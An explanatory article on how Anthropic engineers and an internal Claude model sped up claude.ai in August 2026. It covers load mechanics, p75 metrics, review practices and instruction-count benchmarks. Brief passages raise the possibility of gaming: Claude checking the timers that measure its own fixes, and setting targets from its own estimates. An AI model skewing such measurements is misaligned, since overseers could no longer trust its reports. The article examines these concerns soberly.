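# How Claude made claude.ai about three times faster in August 2026

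## What was made faster, and how the speed of a web app is measured

Anthropic, an American AI company, offers its Claude models to the public through a website, claude.ai, and a desktop app. Users had complained that both were slow. Between 13 and 27 August 2026, Anthropic's engineers and an internal Claude model made them about three times faster. Claude looked for bottlenecks, built tests, wrote fixes and monitored each release, while the engineers set goals, decided on trade-offs and approved every code change. In those two weeks they merged more than 3,000 changes without causing an incident that reached customers or having to withdraw any released code. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026), published on 23 September, describes this sprint.

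"Faster" here refers to the app around the model. The sprint cut the time users spend waiting for claude.ai to load the page, open old conversations and respond to clicks and keys. Users also wait for Claude to write an answer, but that time depends on the model and the machines that run it. Anthropic works on that separately, and the sprint's figures don't include it. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic released a faster model, Claude Opus 5.5, one day before the account of the sprint appeared. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 generates responses over 30% faster than its predecessor, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can also pay double the usual price for a "fast mode" that runs up to 2.5 times faster.

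Those figures cover four actions that together make up 95% of what people do in the app: launching it, starting a conversation, loading an existing conversation and sending a message. For sending a message, Wang and colleagues counted only the delay on the user's own device, not the time the model takes to reply.

The engineers timed the journeys in Chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, three products that share the app. In Chat, the user and Claude exchange questions and answers. Claude Code is a programming agent. The user describes a task, and Claude reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the task is finished. Claude Cowork works the same way on office tasks such as sorting files or drafting documents and spreadsheets. A session in Claude Code or Cowork can produce a long record of steps, and the app may have to fetch and draw all of them again when the user returns.

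### What happens during a page load

When someone opens claude.ai in a new browser tab, the browser downloads an HTML file, which describes the structure of the page, from Anthropic's servers. For a simple online article, that file contains most of what the browser needs. In a typical web app, the HTML contains little more than a list of other files to download. Those files contain the app's program, written in JavaScript, the language that browsers run. Downloading them can take seconds on a slow connection.

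JavaScript arrives as source text, which a processor cannot execute directly. In Chrome, Google's JavaScript engine, V8, has to parse the text (work out its grammatical structure) and compile it into a form it can run, immediately before running the script. This work adds "considerable overhead", according to V8's *Code caching*, so Chrome tries to avoid repeating it. V8's *Code caching for JavaScript developers* explains that on the first visit, Chrome downloads the file, has V8 compile it and keeps a copy of the file. On the second visit, Chrome skips the download, but V8 compiles the script again, and Chrome saves the compiled code next to the file. V8 can use the saved code only from the third visit on. When a new release changes a file, every browser has to repeat this process for that file.

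Even a large cut in compilation time may shorten a page load only slightly, because compilation is one of several delays. A later version of the cache also kept functions that V8 compiles while the script is running. V8's *Improved code caching* reports that this cut the time for parsing and compiling by 20–40% compared with the earlier cache. On Android phones, however, the overall page-load measures improved by only 1–2%.

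Once the program is ready, V8 runs it, and the first big job is to build the visible page. Claude.ai does this with React, a widely used JavaScript library that Meta created. A React program consists of components, which are functions that take in data (say, a list of conversations) and return a description of one piece of the screen (the sidebar that lists them). React calls these functions, works out which elements the page needs, creates them, and connects each one to the code that should run when a user clicks on it or types into it. If the server has already sent finished HTML for part of the page, React still has to go through that part and make these connections. Programmers call this step hydration, and until it happens, a visible button may not respond to clicks.

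The browser does nearly all of this on one "main thread", which handles tasks one at a time, including keystrokes and clicks. While a long piece of JavaScript runs on it, the page cannot respond, and the letters a user types appear late.

The page also needs the user's own data from Anthropic's servers, such as the account's settings, the titles of past conversations and perhaps the messages in one of them. If the program requests this data only after it has started, the user waits for another trip across the network. If one request depends on the answer to another, the user waits for those trips one after the other. React also has more to draw each time data arrives.

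Most of the time lost in a page load comes from each stage waiting for the one before it. Engineers can shorten a stage, start it earlier, or let the user begin before it has finished. The measured load time also depends on which moment counts as the end. For a fresh load of claude.ai, the engineers measured the time until the user could type, which fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55.

Moving from one conversation to another skips much of the sequence because the program is already running. The delay comes mainly from fetching messages and redrawing the screen. The desktop app has an extra step at the start, because it has to launch its own program before it can show the interface. That program also contains V8, so it can use V8's code caching.

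### Field, lab and the 75th percentile

A lab measurement times the app on a machine that the developers control, while a field measurement, also known as real user monitoring, collects timings from users' devices. The two can give very different results for the same page. *Why lab and field data can be different*, a guide on web.dev, Google's site for web developers, gives an example in which a page's main content took 3.0 seconds to appear in the lab but appeared within 1.8 seconds in three quarters of real visits. Caching is one common reason, because a lab test usually starts with nothing saved, whereas many real visitors have been to the site before. Field times can also be slower than lab times, when users have older computers and worse connections than the developers do.

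web.dev advises developers to set their priorities by field data, since this is what users actually go through. But a field measurement comes late: the new code has to be in use before anyone can time it. It is also uncontrolled, because the visitors on one day are not the same people, on the same networks, as the visitors two weeks earlier. During the sprint the engineers used field measurements for the before-and-after results, and lab measurements to judge a fix before any user had it.

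Field measurement produces many numbers, which someone then has to reduce to one. Load times typically cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow loads. Conffab's *Overview of the Core Web Vitals metrics* shows a typical case, in which most loads take one to two seconds, a few take a few hundred milliseconds and a few take several seconds. The mean is a poor summary of times distributed this way. The table below uses eight invented load times, sorted from fastest to slowest. The 75th percentile (p75) is the time within which three quarters of the loads finish. With eight loads, it is the sixth value.

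| Case | Eight load times (seconds) | Mean | p75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 12.0 | 2.15 | 1.0 |
| The slowest user gets a better connection | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 4.0 | 1.15 | 1.0 |
| A fix saves everyone 0.3 seconds | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 11.7 | 1.85 | 0.7 |

In the original case the mean is 2.15 seconds, although seven of the eight users waited less than that. One person's better connection nearly halves the mean, with no change to the app. The real improvement, which helps everybody, lowers the mean by only 14% but p75 by 30%.

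A higher percentile would cover more users, but the slowest loads would affect it more. web.dev's *How the Core Web Vitals metrics thresholds were defined* (2020) explains why Google chose p75 for rating websites. Out of 100 visits, five very slow ones are enough to distort the 95th percentile, while it takes 25 to distort the 75th. An article in the Web Performance Calendar objects that a quarter of visits can be far too many to leave out, and calls p75 mainly a compliance metric. In the second row of the table, for example, the slowest user's wait fell by eight seconds and p75 did not change. A p75 figure for claude.ai likewise doesn't show how the slowest quarter of loads changed.

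Whether people notice a saving depends on how long the wait is before and after it. According to web.dev, which draws on older research into perception, a reaction feels instantaneous if it comes within about 0.1 seconds. In one of the experiments it cites, participants watched one object on a screen touch another, which then began to move. They saw the first object as causing the movement if the gap was no more than 0.1 seconds, but not if it was longer than 0.2 seconds. The usual rule for longer waits is that people begin to lose focus on a task after one second, though the studies behind it give a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 seconds. The fresh load of claude.ai went from just above that range to near its lower end.

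### How a change reaches users

Programmers at a company like Anthropic propose changes to a shared body of code rather than editing it directly. Whoever writes a change, person or AI, opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the shared code. It shows line by line what the change would add and remove. A server then automatically builds the app with the change included and runs tests to check that everything they cover still works, a routine known as continuous integration, or CI. A reviewer then reads the change and approves it or sends it back.

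How Anthropic reviews code changes depends on the stakes. Willison (2026), a developer who interviewed two members of the Claude Code team, reported in July that the team still manually reviews critical changes to Claude Code. According to his notes on an Anthropic presentation, every team at the company uses its automated Code Review tool. In the sprint, a human approved every change.

After the change is approved, it is merged, or added to the shared code. Users get it only with the next deploy, when the company puts a new version of the app on its servers. A browser gets the new version the next time it loads the page, but some parts of a desktop app don't change until the user's computer installs an update.

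Even then, the new code may not run yet. Programmers can put it behind a feature flag, a switch outside the app that lets them turn the code on for chosen users, such as the company's own staff. If something goes wrong, they turn the flag off. Without a flag, the company has to do a rollback, which means returning the app to an earlier version. A release usually contains many people's work, and a rollback removes all of it. With more than 200 changes merged a day during the sprint, rolling back one bad change could have removed many good ones too.

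### Claude Tag and the model behind it

The engineers ran the sprint from a single channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, and gave Claude its tasks there through Claude Tag. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presented the product on 23 June as a beta for business customers. An administrator adds Claude to selected channels and decides which tools, data and code it may use in each. Anyone in the channel can then write "@Claude" followed by a request. Claude splits the task into stages, works through them and posts the result in the same thread.

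This differs from a private chat in several ways. Everyone in a channel works with the same Claude, so one person can pick up a task where a colleague left it. Claude remembers what it has learned from the channel, and it can schedule its own work over hours or days while people do other things. It can also join in without being asked. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) reports that Claude decides when to do this based on the conversation, its memory and any standing instructions. Administrators can cap spending and see everything Claude has done and who requested it.

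Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8 when it launched in June, but for the sprint the engineers used an internal research model, which Wang and colleagues describe only as roughly comparable to Opus 5.5. Anthropic has tested Opus 5.5 on very similar work. When asked to cut the load times of every page in a web app, it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Opus 5 reduced load times by less on the same task and changed the app's behaviour. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, so the engineers had a model of about that strength almost six weeks before their customers did.

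## Claude's share of Anthropic's engineering before August 2026

A year before the sprint, Anthropic's engineers used Claude every day but supervised it closely. The best evidence is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of the company's own staff published in December 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code from February and August of that year.

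On average, the staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Staff tended to hand over tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and kept design and high-level decisions for themselves.

The transcripts show that Claude was quickly becoming more independent. The longest run of actions it took in a session without human input, such as editing a file or running a command, rose from an average of 9.8 in February to 21.2 in August. Over the same period, the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also got harder, moving from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale of complexity. A typical task at the lower level was finding out why a piece of Python code would not load. An example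 at the higher level was building and optimising caches, a standard way to speed up a web app.

Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, such as documentation, tests, dashboards and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Some of this work was fixing "papercuts", small annoyances that programmers usually put off for more urgent work. The researchers classified 8.6% of the Claude Code tasks in the transcripts as papercut fixes, including tidying badly structured code and building tools to visualise performance.

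Much of the work in a speed sprint consists of small fixes that are hard to justify if each takes an engineer a day. For example, a part of the page that redraws too often may delay each user by only a few milliseconds. If each fix takes only a few minutes of an engineer's attention, hundreds of them become worth making. Staff also tend to delegate work that is easy to check, and they can check a speed fix by timing the page.

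The survey figures are rough. About half the respondents answered a Slack post and the rest answered direct messages, which had a 31% response rate, so keen users of Claude may be over-represented. Respondents were asked for their names in the first item of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so their answers were not anonymous. They also had to recall their use of AI a year earlier and pick a band 20 percentage points wide, which makes the average of 28% look more exact than it is. The transcripts don't depend on memory, but because of how the researchers sampled them, they show only how the mix of tasks changed, not how much more work Claude was doing in total.

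### From a few percent of the code to more than 80%

Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into production code, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on its use of AI to develop AI. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative, because the company's method misses some of Claude's lines and because other programs, rather than people, generate some of the remainder.

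Each engineer was also merging more code. The daily number of lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the period of comparison as 2021–2025. Since output was already rising in 2025, that baseline should give a somewhat smaller multiple.)

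Many of the staff, though not all, believed that Claude's code was still lower in quality than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the essay. Quality here means that another engineer can understand the code and build on it. To judge whether the code works, Anthropic tracks how often Claude completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the model that did the work.

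In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude) by a factor of 1,000. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Fixing other people's bugs is slow for humans because they have to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The job resembled the August sprint in that Claude made many small repairs and progress could be measured with a single number. Claude had also become much better at making programs run faster. On Anthropic's standard test of speeding up a small AI training program, its average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026.

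By the summer, staff were giving Claude much of its work through Slack. When Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June, it reported that its internal version created 65% of the product team's code, and that staff spent much more of their time delegating to many Claudes at once. In July, Willison gave the same percentage for the Claude Code team, but as a share of product engineering pull requests. The engineers who ran the sprint were therefore using a method their colleagues already relied on.

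*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that in a typical session people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. The sessions were not specific to Anthropic's staff. At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure covers work on models rather than the website, but it dates from the month of the sprint.

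### Why lines and merges are a weak measure

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure for code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since a long solution adds more lines than a short one, and sometimes the best way to speed up a page is to delete code. Merges are no better as a measure. An engineer who splits one job into ten pull requests has ten merges instead of one, with the same result for users. AI makes both lines and merges easy to produce, so the counts can rise while the average value of each line or merge falls.

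Other estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams who already had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful new model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

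These figures can all be right, since they measure different things. A large speedup in writing code can produce a much smaller speedup overall, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and Claude makes it eight times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review was one of the slow parts and had become a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

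Outsiders have found it hard to measure the overall gain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied a large amount of Anthropic's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

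The speed sprint is easier to judge than most engineering work because its goal was to make users wait less. The engineers could measure the wait directly, regardless of how many lines of code or merges the work took.

### The faults of spring 2026

While Claude was taking over more of Anthropic's coding, the company made its own programming product, Claude Code, worse for several weeks. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's post-mortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the models, which had not themselves changed.

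| Change | Purpose | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default "effort", which controls how long the model thinks | Shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clear Claude's old reasoning when a session has been idle for over an hour | Make the session faster and cheaper to resume | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things |
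| Instruct the model to keep its messages short | Reduce wordiness | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company expected users to accept this trade-off, but users said they would rather have the more intelligent version by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

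The second change contained a bug that got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. The bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic had tested the third change internally for several weeks without seeing any harm. Engineers found the 3% drop only later, when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

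Since the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the reports apart from normal variation in user feedback. Some users collected their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 actions, and found that Claude had become less inclined to study the code before editing it and reasoned less deeply (InfoQ, 2026). The post-mortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints of the previous two months had been "grounded in real problems".

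The episode is relevant to the August sprint because two of the three changes were meant to make Claude Code faster. The lower effort setting reduced waiting, and a team that looked only at response times would have called it a success. The episode also shows that a serious bug could pass all of the company's checks and stay in the product for 15 days. Anthropic did not say whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty code, so it can't show which of them makes more mistakes.

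Afterwards, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised broader evaluations, a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less intelligent, so that it could catch faults before they reached most users. Slowdowns are easier to detect than worse reasoning because users' devices can report load times automatically, whereas it took weeks of complaints to establish that Claude was reasoning less well.

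### Complaints about slowness

Some of the complaints that led to the spring's changes were about waiting. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the effort level to high. Users soon reported that the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, so the company lowered the setting on 4 March. These delays came from the model rather than the app.

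The complaints behind the sprint were about the app itself. Wang and colleagues write that users "had been telling us it was slow, and they were right", but give no dates or numbers. Some of those users may have been waiting for the model, since both kinds of delay can look the same on the screen. But field measurements from 13 August, the first day of the sprint, show that the app itself was slow. A quarter of desktop launches took longer than 6.3 seconds, and the app added more than 0.9 seconds of delay to a quarter of the messages sent in Cowork's cloud sessions.

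## The first three days: instructions, baselines and planned fixes

Before the sprint, the engineers created a Slack channel for the speed of claude.ai and the desktop app, and posted a message there describing Claude's job, which Wang and colleagues quote in part. Claude was to watch each deploy for slowdowns, check that the existing measurements were accurate and complete, and keep the dashboards in order. It was also to fix problems it noticed, propose larger projects and keep its "human teammates" informed. The engineers added that they wanted Claude "to become as autonomous as possible", but knew that full autonomy was not possible yet.

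In Claude Tag, such a message is a standing instruction. According to Anthropic's guide for new users, anyone can give one by telling Claude in the channel how to behave there. Claude saves it to the channel's memory and applies it in everyone's threads. Many standing instructions are modest, such as an example in Anthropic's advice on using the product: keep replies to three sentences unless someone asks for detail. The sprint's instruction was broader, more like a job description.

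Each thread in a channel has its own Claude session and its own sandbox, a temporary computer in the cloud. According to Anthropic's description of the system, sessions do not share their state directly, so Claude may not know in one thread what it is doing in another. But it reads the channel's shared notes in every thread, so the engineers could open a new thread about one slow button without explaining the whole project again.

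Several of the duties required Claude to start work without a request. Claude Tag allows this, since a schedule or an event in the code repository can start a session. Claude usually posts the code it writes as a draft pull request, so the engineers were giving it more freedom to find and begin work but still decided what to merge. They also invited it to propose projects, the kind of high-level decision that Anthropic's staff had mostly made themselves a year earlier.

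Claude was responsible both for improving the app's measured speed and for checking the timers that measured it. This was a risk because a faulty timer that stopped too early would make the app seem faster, and the model checking the timer would be the same one that had written the fix. The main protection was that the engineers could read every thread and had to approve changes to the timers, just like changes to the app.

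### Four journeys, thirteen measurements

To decide what to make faster, the engineers first asked Claude to analyse usage data from Datadog, a commercial service that collects data on how software runs. Claude queried Datadog through an MCP server, a standard kind of connection between AI models and other software. It found that four user journeys made up 95% of activity.

Choosing the most common actions kept the engineers from spending the sprint on pages that few people open. But a rare action can be very slow without affecting the results, and someone who waits a minute for an unusual task may be more annoyed than someone who waits an extra half second for a common one.

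The engineers split the journeys into thirteen measurements, timing the website and the desktop app separately and, after launch, also timing each product separately. The table shows the 75th percentile for each measurement on 13 August, in milliseconds.

| Journey | Website | Desktop app |
|---|---|---|
| Launching the app | 3,085 | 6,310 |
| Starting a conversation | Chat 416 | Chat 460, Claude Code 837 |
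| Loading a conversation | Chat 1,557 | Chat 1,353, Claude Code 545, Cowork 2,566 |
| Sending a message (delay on the user's device) | Chat 180 | Chat 140, Claude Code 250, Cowork 928 |

The desktop launch is a "cold start", meaning the app is not already running. The Cowork figures are for sessions that run in the cloud. The thirteen measurements did not include starting a new Cowork session.

The existing timers were not directly comparable, so the engineers added new ones until every measurement began when the user did something, such as clicking on a conversation, and ended when the result was on the screen. A timer that starts only when the app sends a request to the server misses any delay between the click and the request.

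The new timers also separated time spent on the user's device from time spent on Anthropic's servers. If, for example, a conversation takes 1,500 milliseconds to load and the server accounts for 1,000 of them, faster drawing can save at most 500. Saving more would require speeding up the server or requesting the data earlier.

### Targets built from estimates

The engineers then picked about twenty projects by hand, each meant to speed up one of the journeys. Claude estimated how many milliseconds each project would save, and the engineers set a target for each journey by subtracting its estimated savings from its current time. Some projects were fairly large, but the engineers thought they could probably finish most of the projects in two weeks.

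This method ties each target to specific work, whereas a round number such as "twice as fast" may be impossible or too easy. But the targets could include only savings that someone had already thought of, so they left out undiscovered causes of delay.

The combined saving from several projects also isn't always the sum of their separate savings. Suppose a page waits for two requests that run at the same time, one taking 500 milliseconds and the other 400. Cutting the first to 200 saves only 100, because the page still waits for the second. Cutting only the second to 200 saves nothing. Cutting both saves 300, three times the sum of the separate savings. The sum can also be too high, when two projects remove the same delay.

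### Five of the planned fixes

Wang and colleagues describe five of the planned fixes. Two were for launching the app and three for moving between conversations.

The first fix was to the composer, the box where users type messages to Claude. Most people who open claude.ai want to type something, but they had to wait for React to start. The engineers put a static composer in the HTML file so that it appears with the page. A browser can handle typing in a simple text box without JavaScript, so users can begin a message while React is still starting.

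An earlier rebuild of the site had probably made this easier. BestHub's *Claude.ai Drops SSR, Embraces Vite*, a summary of another site's article, reports that Anthropic announced the rebuild on 20 March. Instead of having Anthropic's servers put pages together on request, the site began using ready-made files delivered from machines close to the user. According to BestHub, this cut the 75th-percentile wait for the first data by 65%. If so, the times from 13 August include a gain made before the sprint.

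The static composer directly affected the measured launch time, because the engineers counted a fresh load of the website as finished once the user could type. The fix could lower that number even if the list of past conversations appeared no sooner. Users with a new question do save time, but those who want to reopen an old conversation may gain much less.

A possible drawback is that programmers now have two composers to maintain. If the two look different, the box may jump when the full version takes over. If the handover goes wrong, the user could lose what they have typed. Typing may also lag while React keeps the main thread busy.

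The second launch fix was for the desktop app, whose cold start was the slowest of the thirteen measurements. The app's main process, which starts first and opens the window, is partly written in JavaScript, and V8 had been compiling this code from scratch. The engineers compiled it in advance and saved the result in a code cache, which V8 can load instead. When V8's developers introduced code caching in Chrome, they found that it halved the time it took to get scripts ready to run, on average. The whole launch speeds up by less than that. Chrome's cache helps only from the third visit on, but a cache that comes with the app can help the first time someone opens a new version.

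Code caching adds work to every release. A code cache becomes useless when the script changes, and it may also stop working when the engine changes. Node.js, a program that uses V8 to run JavaScript outside the browser, cannot reuse a compile cache that a different version created. Anthropic therefore has to produce new caches as it updates the app, and including them makes the download larger. If a cache doesn't match, V8 has to compile the code again, so the cache saves no time.

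The website can't avoid this problem in the same way, because each browser makes its own cache. The V8 team advises web developers to change code as rarely as possible and to consider limiting weekly deploys. The rapid merging during the sprint went against this advice, so some of the fixes may have helped users more once releases slowed.

The next fix also involved the composer. When a user switched conversations, the app removed the composer and built a new one that looked almost identical. The engineers kept the existing one "mounted" instead, which in React means the component stays on the page. React then has less to build, so the user can type sooner.

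But a composer that stays on the page, unlike a new one, may still hold a half-written message or an attached file from the previous conversation. Programmers have to make sure the app clears or swaps these each time the user changes conversations. If they miss a case, a user could send something private to the wrong conversation, which in a shared project might be worse than a short delay.

The fourth fix made the app request a conversation when the user moves the pointer onto its title. Before, the app waited for the click. People usually point at a title shortly before they click it, so the data can start loading earlier. If it takes 400 milliseconds to arrive and the user clicks after 250, they wait only another 150 milliseconds.

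Some of these requests are wasted. A user who moves the pointer down the sidebar may pass over ten titles and open one, or none. The extra requests use the user's connection and Anthropic's servers, and enough of them could slow down requests that people are waiting for. Programmers can limit the waste by having the app wait until the pointer has rested on a title for a moment, but this also gives the request less of a head start. The measurements would not show the waste directly, since each one began with the user's click. The requests don't help people on touchscreens, who have no pointer to hover with.

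The last of the five fixes cut re-renders of the sidebar by 90%. A React component re-renders when React calls its function again to check whether its part of the screen should change. This often happens when nothing there has changed. A sidebar may contain a long list of conversations, and re-rendering it repeatedly keeps the main thread busy while the user waits for something else.

Wang and colleagues do not explain in their summary of this fix how they cut the re-renders. A common method is to have React remember a component's inputs and skip re-rendering it if they haven't changed. Storing and comparing the inputs takes a little time and memory, so this can make a simple component slower. If a programmer sets it up wrongly, the sidebar may also fail to update, for instance by showing an old title after the user renames a conversation.

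The 90% is a reduction in the number of re-renders, not in time. If the sidebar accounted for a fifth of the work in opening a conversation, and all re-renders took equally long, the fix would remove 18% of that work.

### Twelve of thirteen targets by day three

The engineers met twelve of their thirteen targets by the third day. Claude and the engineers may have worked much faster than anyone had expected, or the targets may have been too low. Claude had supplied the estimates behind the targets, so if it underestimated what the projects would save, it also made its own goals easier to reach. It could have done this unintentionally, by estimating cautiously.

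There is good evidence that the work was fast. The engineers had expected most of the projects to take up to two weeks, independently of Claude's millisecond estimates, but the planned projects were finished early. The sprint as a whole surprised the engineers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*, quotes Issac G. as saying that nobody could have convinced him of it even six months earlier.

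The targets were also low compared with what turned out to be possible, partly because they included only the savings expected from about twenty known projects. The engineers had left room for Claude to propose its own projects, and these soon grew and took the results far beyond the original goals. Some of these new projects may also have helped to meet the targets by day three. Four of the thirteen targets were for sending messages, and the engineers must have met at least three of those, yet none of the five fixes described above was mainly about sending.

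Checking the accuracy of Claude's estimates would require comparing each project's predicted saving with the actual one, but Wang and colleagues give neither the estimates nor the target values when they describe the targets. Without them, "twelve of thirteen" shows that the plan was too cautious, but not by how much. The count also gives the same weight to a six-second launch as to a message that takes 0.14 seconds to send. The change in waiting times is better evidence of what the sprint achieved, because it doesn't depend on how ambitious the targets were. By 27 August, the thirteen measurements were on average about three times faster.

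With most of the sprint left, the engineers set new targets and asked Claude for more ideas. They told it they had ended up "funding nearly every project" on the original list and more. They asked what they had not yet explored, where the biggest opportunities were and "what can we hill climb on", and said they were open to "WACKY ideas".

Hill climbing means changing something repeatedly and keeping each change that improves a measured number. It suits an AI agent that can try many versions of a fix, including overnight, but it works only if the agent can quickly tell whether a change helped. The thirteen field measurements came too late to provide that feedback.

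## Benchmarks that count work instead of time

If Claude had ten ideas for speeding up one function, finding the best through field measurements could take days, and users would be running the worse ones in the meantime. Wang and colleagues had wanted from the start to test ideas faster than they released new versions, so they looked for lab measurements that Claude could use to check its own prototypes.

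Pogorelec reports that timing the code on a developer's machine, which programmers call wall-clock timing, was too noisy for deciding whether to accept a change.

### Why a single timing is unreliable

The same code rarely takes exactly the same time twice. Other programs compete for the processor, the processor slows down when it gets hot, and the data the code needs may or may not be in fast memory. Many companies run their automatic tests on rented machines in a data centre, where timings can vary even more because other customers may be using the same hardware.

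CodSpeed's *Update claude command*, an automatic report on a change to a software project called karva, gives an example. A benchmark that had taken 7.2 seconds took 7.8 with the change, or 8% longer. Judging by its title, the change only edited a command for Claude, which should have no effect on the benchmark. CodSpeed classed the benchmark as "untouched" and warned that timings from standard hosted machines are inconsistent. (It recommends its own steadier machines instead, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.)

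Programmers can detect a small slowdown by timing code only if they repeat the measurement many times. Suppose a benchmark takes 500 milliseconds on average, with noise of 10%, so a typical run is off by about 50 milliseconds. A change then makes the code 2% slower, which adds 10 milliseconds. If an engineer runs each version once, the measured difference is typically off by about 70 milliseconds because both runs are noisy. That error is seven times the slowdown, and the slower version would look faster in 44% of such comparisons.

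Averaging reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many runs. The table below continues the invented example with an automated check that rejects a change if its average time is more than 1% above the old version's. The check can wrongly accept a 2% slowdown or reject a change that makes no difference. Both mistakes are about equally likely because 1% is halfway between no slowdown and a 2% slowdown.

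| Runs of each version | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 25 | 36% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 400 | 8% |
| 1,600 | 0.2% |

Even 400 runs would be too few for a team that merges 200 changes a day. If all 200 were harmless, the check would still reject about 16. With 1,600 runs of each version, it would wrongly reject about one change every two days, but the runs would take 27 minutes per change for this one benchmark. If the machine's noise were 1% instead of 10%, 16 runs would be as accurate as 1,600. But these figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the machine is busy throughout the new version's runs, repeating them doesn't remove the error.

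### Counting instructions with Valgrind

Sam Attard, one of the engineers, asked Claude in the Slack channel what they could use instead of wall-clock timing, and suggested counting JavaScript instructions. An instruction is a single step a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Claude replied eight minutes later that this would work for hot paths (code that runs so often that its speed matters) written purely in JavaScript. It proposed running each benchmark under the tool Valgrind, with Node.js in its predictable mode, and comparing the instruction count with a stored baseline. Claude said this would take one run and need no statistics.

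Valgrind, an open-source tool for examining programs, translates a program's machine code piece by piece, adds code that counts the instructions, and runs the result. This makes the program many times slower but doesn't affect the count. If another program competes for the processor, the run takes longer but executes the same instructions.

JavaScript needs a further precaution because V8 does some of its work on background threads. While a script runs, V8 compiles the most-used functions into faster machine code and frees memory the script no longer needs. The timing of this work normally depends on how busy the machine is. If V8 compiles a function slightly later than in the previous run, the program executes more instructions. Predictable mode makes V8 do this work on a single thread, so it happens at the same points every time. Programmers also have to keep random numbers, the current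 time and network responses out of the benchmark, or fix them in advance.

Programmers save the instruction count for the existing code as a baseline, in a file next to that code. If the baseline is 40,000,000 instructions and a change raises the count to 40,800,000, a single run is enough to show the 2% increase. A new version of Node can also change the count, since its compiler may produce different instructions, so programmers have to measure the baseline again when they update Node.

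### Four counts for the browser

Node runs JavaScript without a web page, so it can't test most of what happens when a user clicks on something in claude.ai. Claude told Attard that instruction counting wasn't available under Chromium, the open-source browser that Google builds Chrome on, and offered four other deterministic counts. Attard asked it to explore Valgrind in one Slack thread and each browser count in its own new thread.

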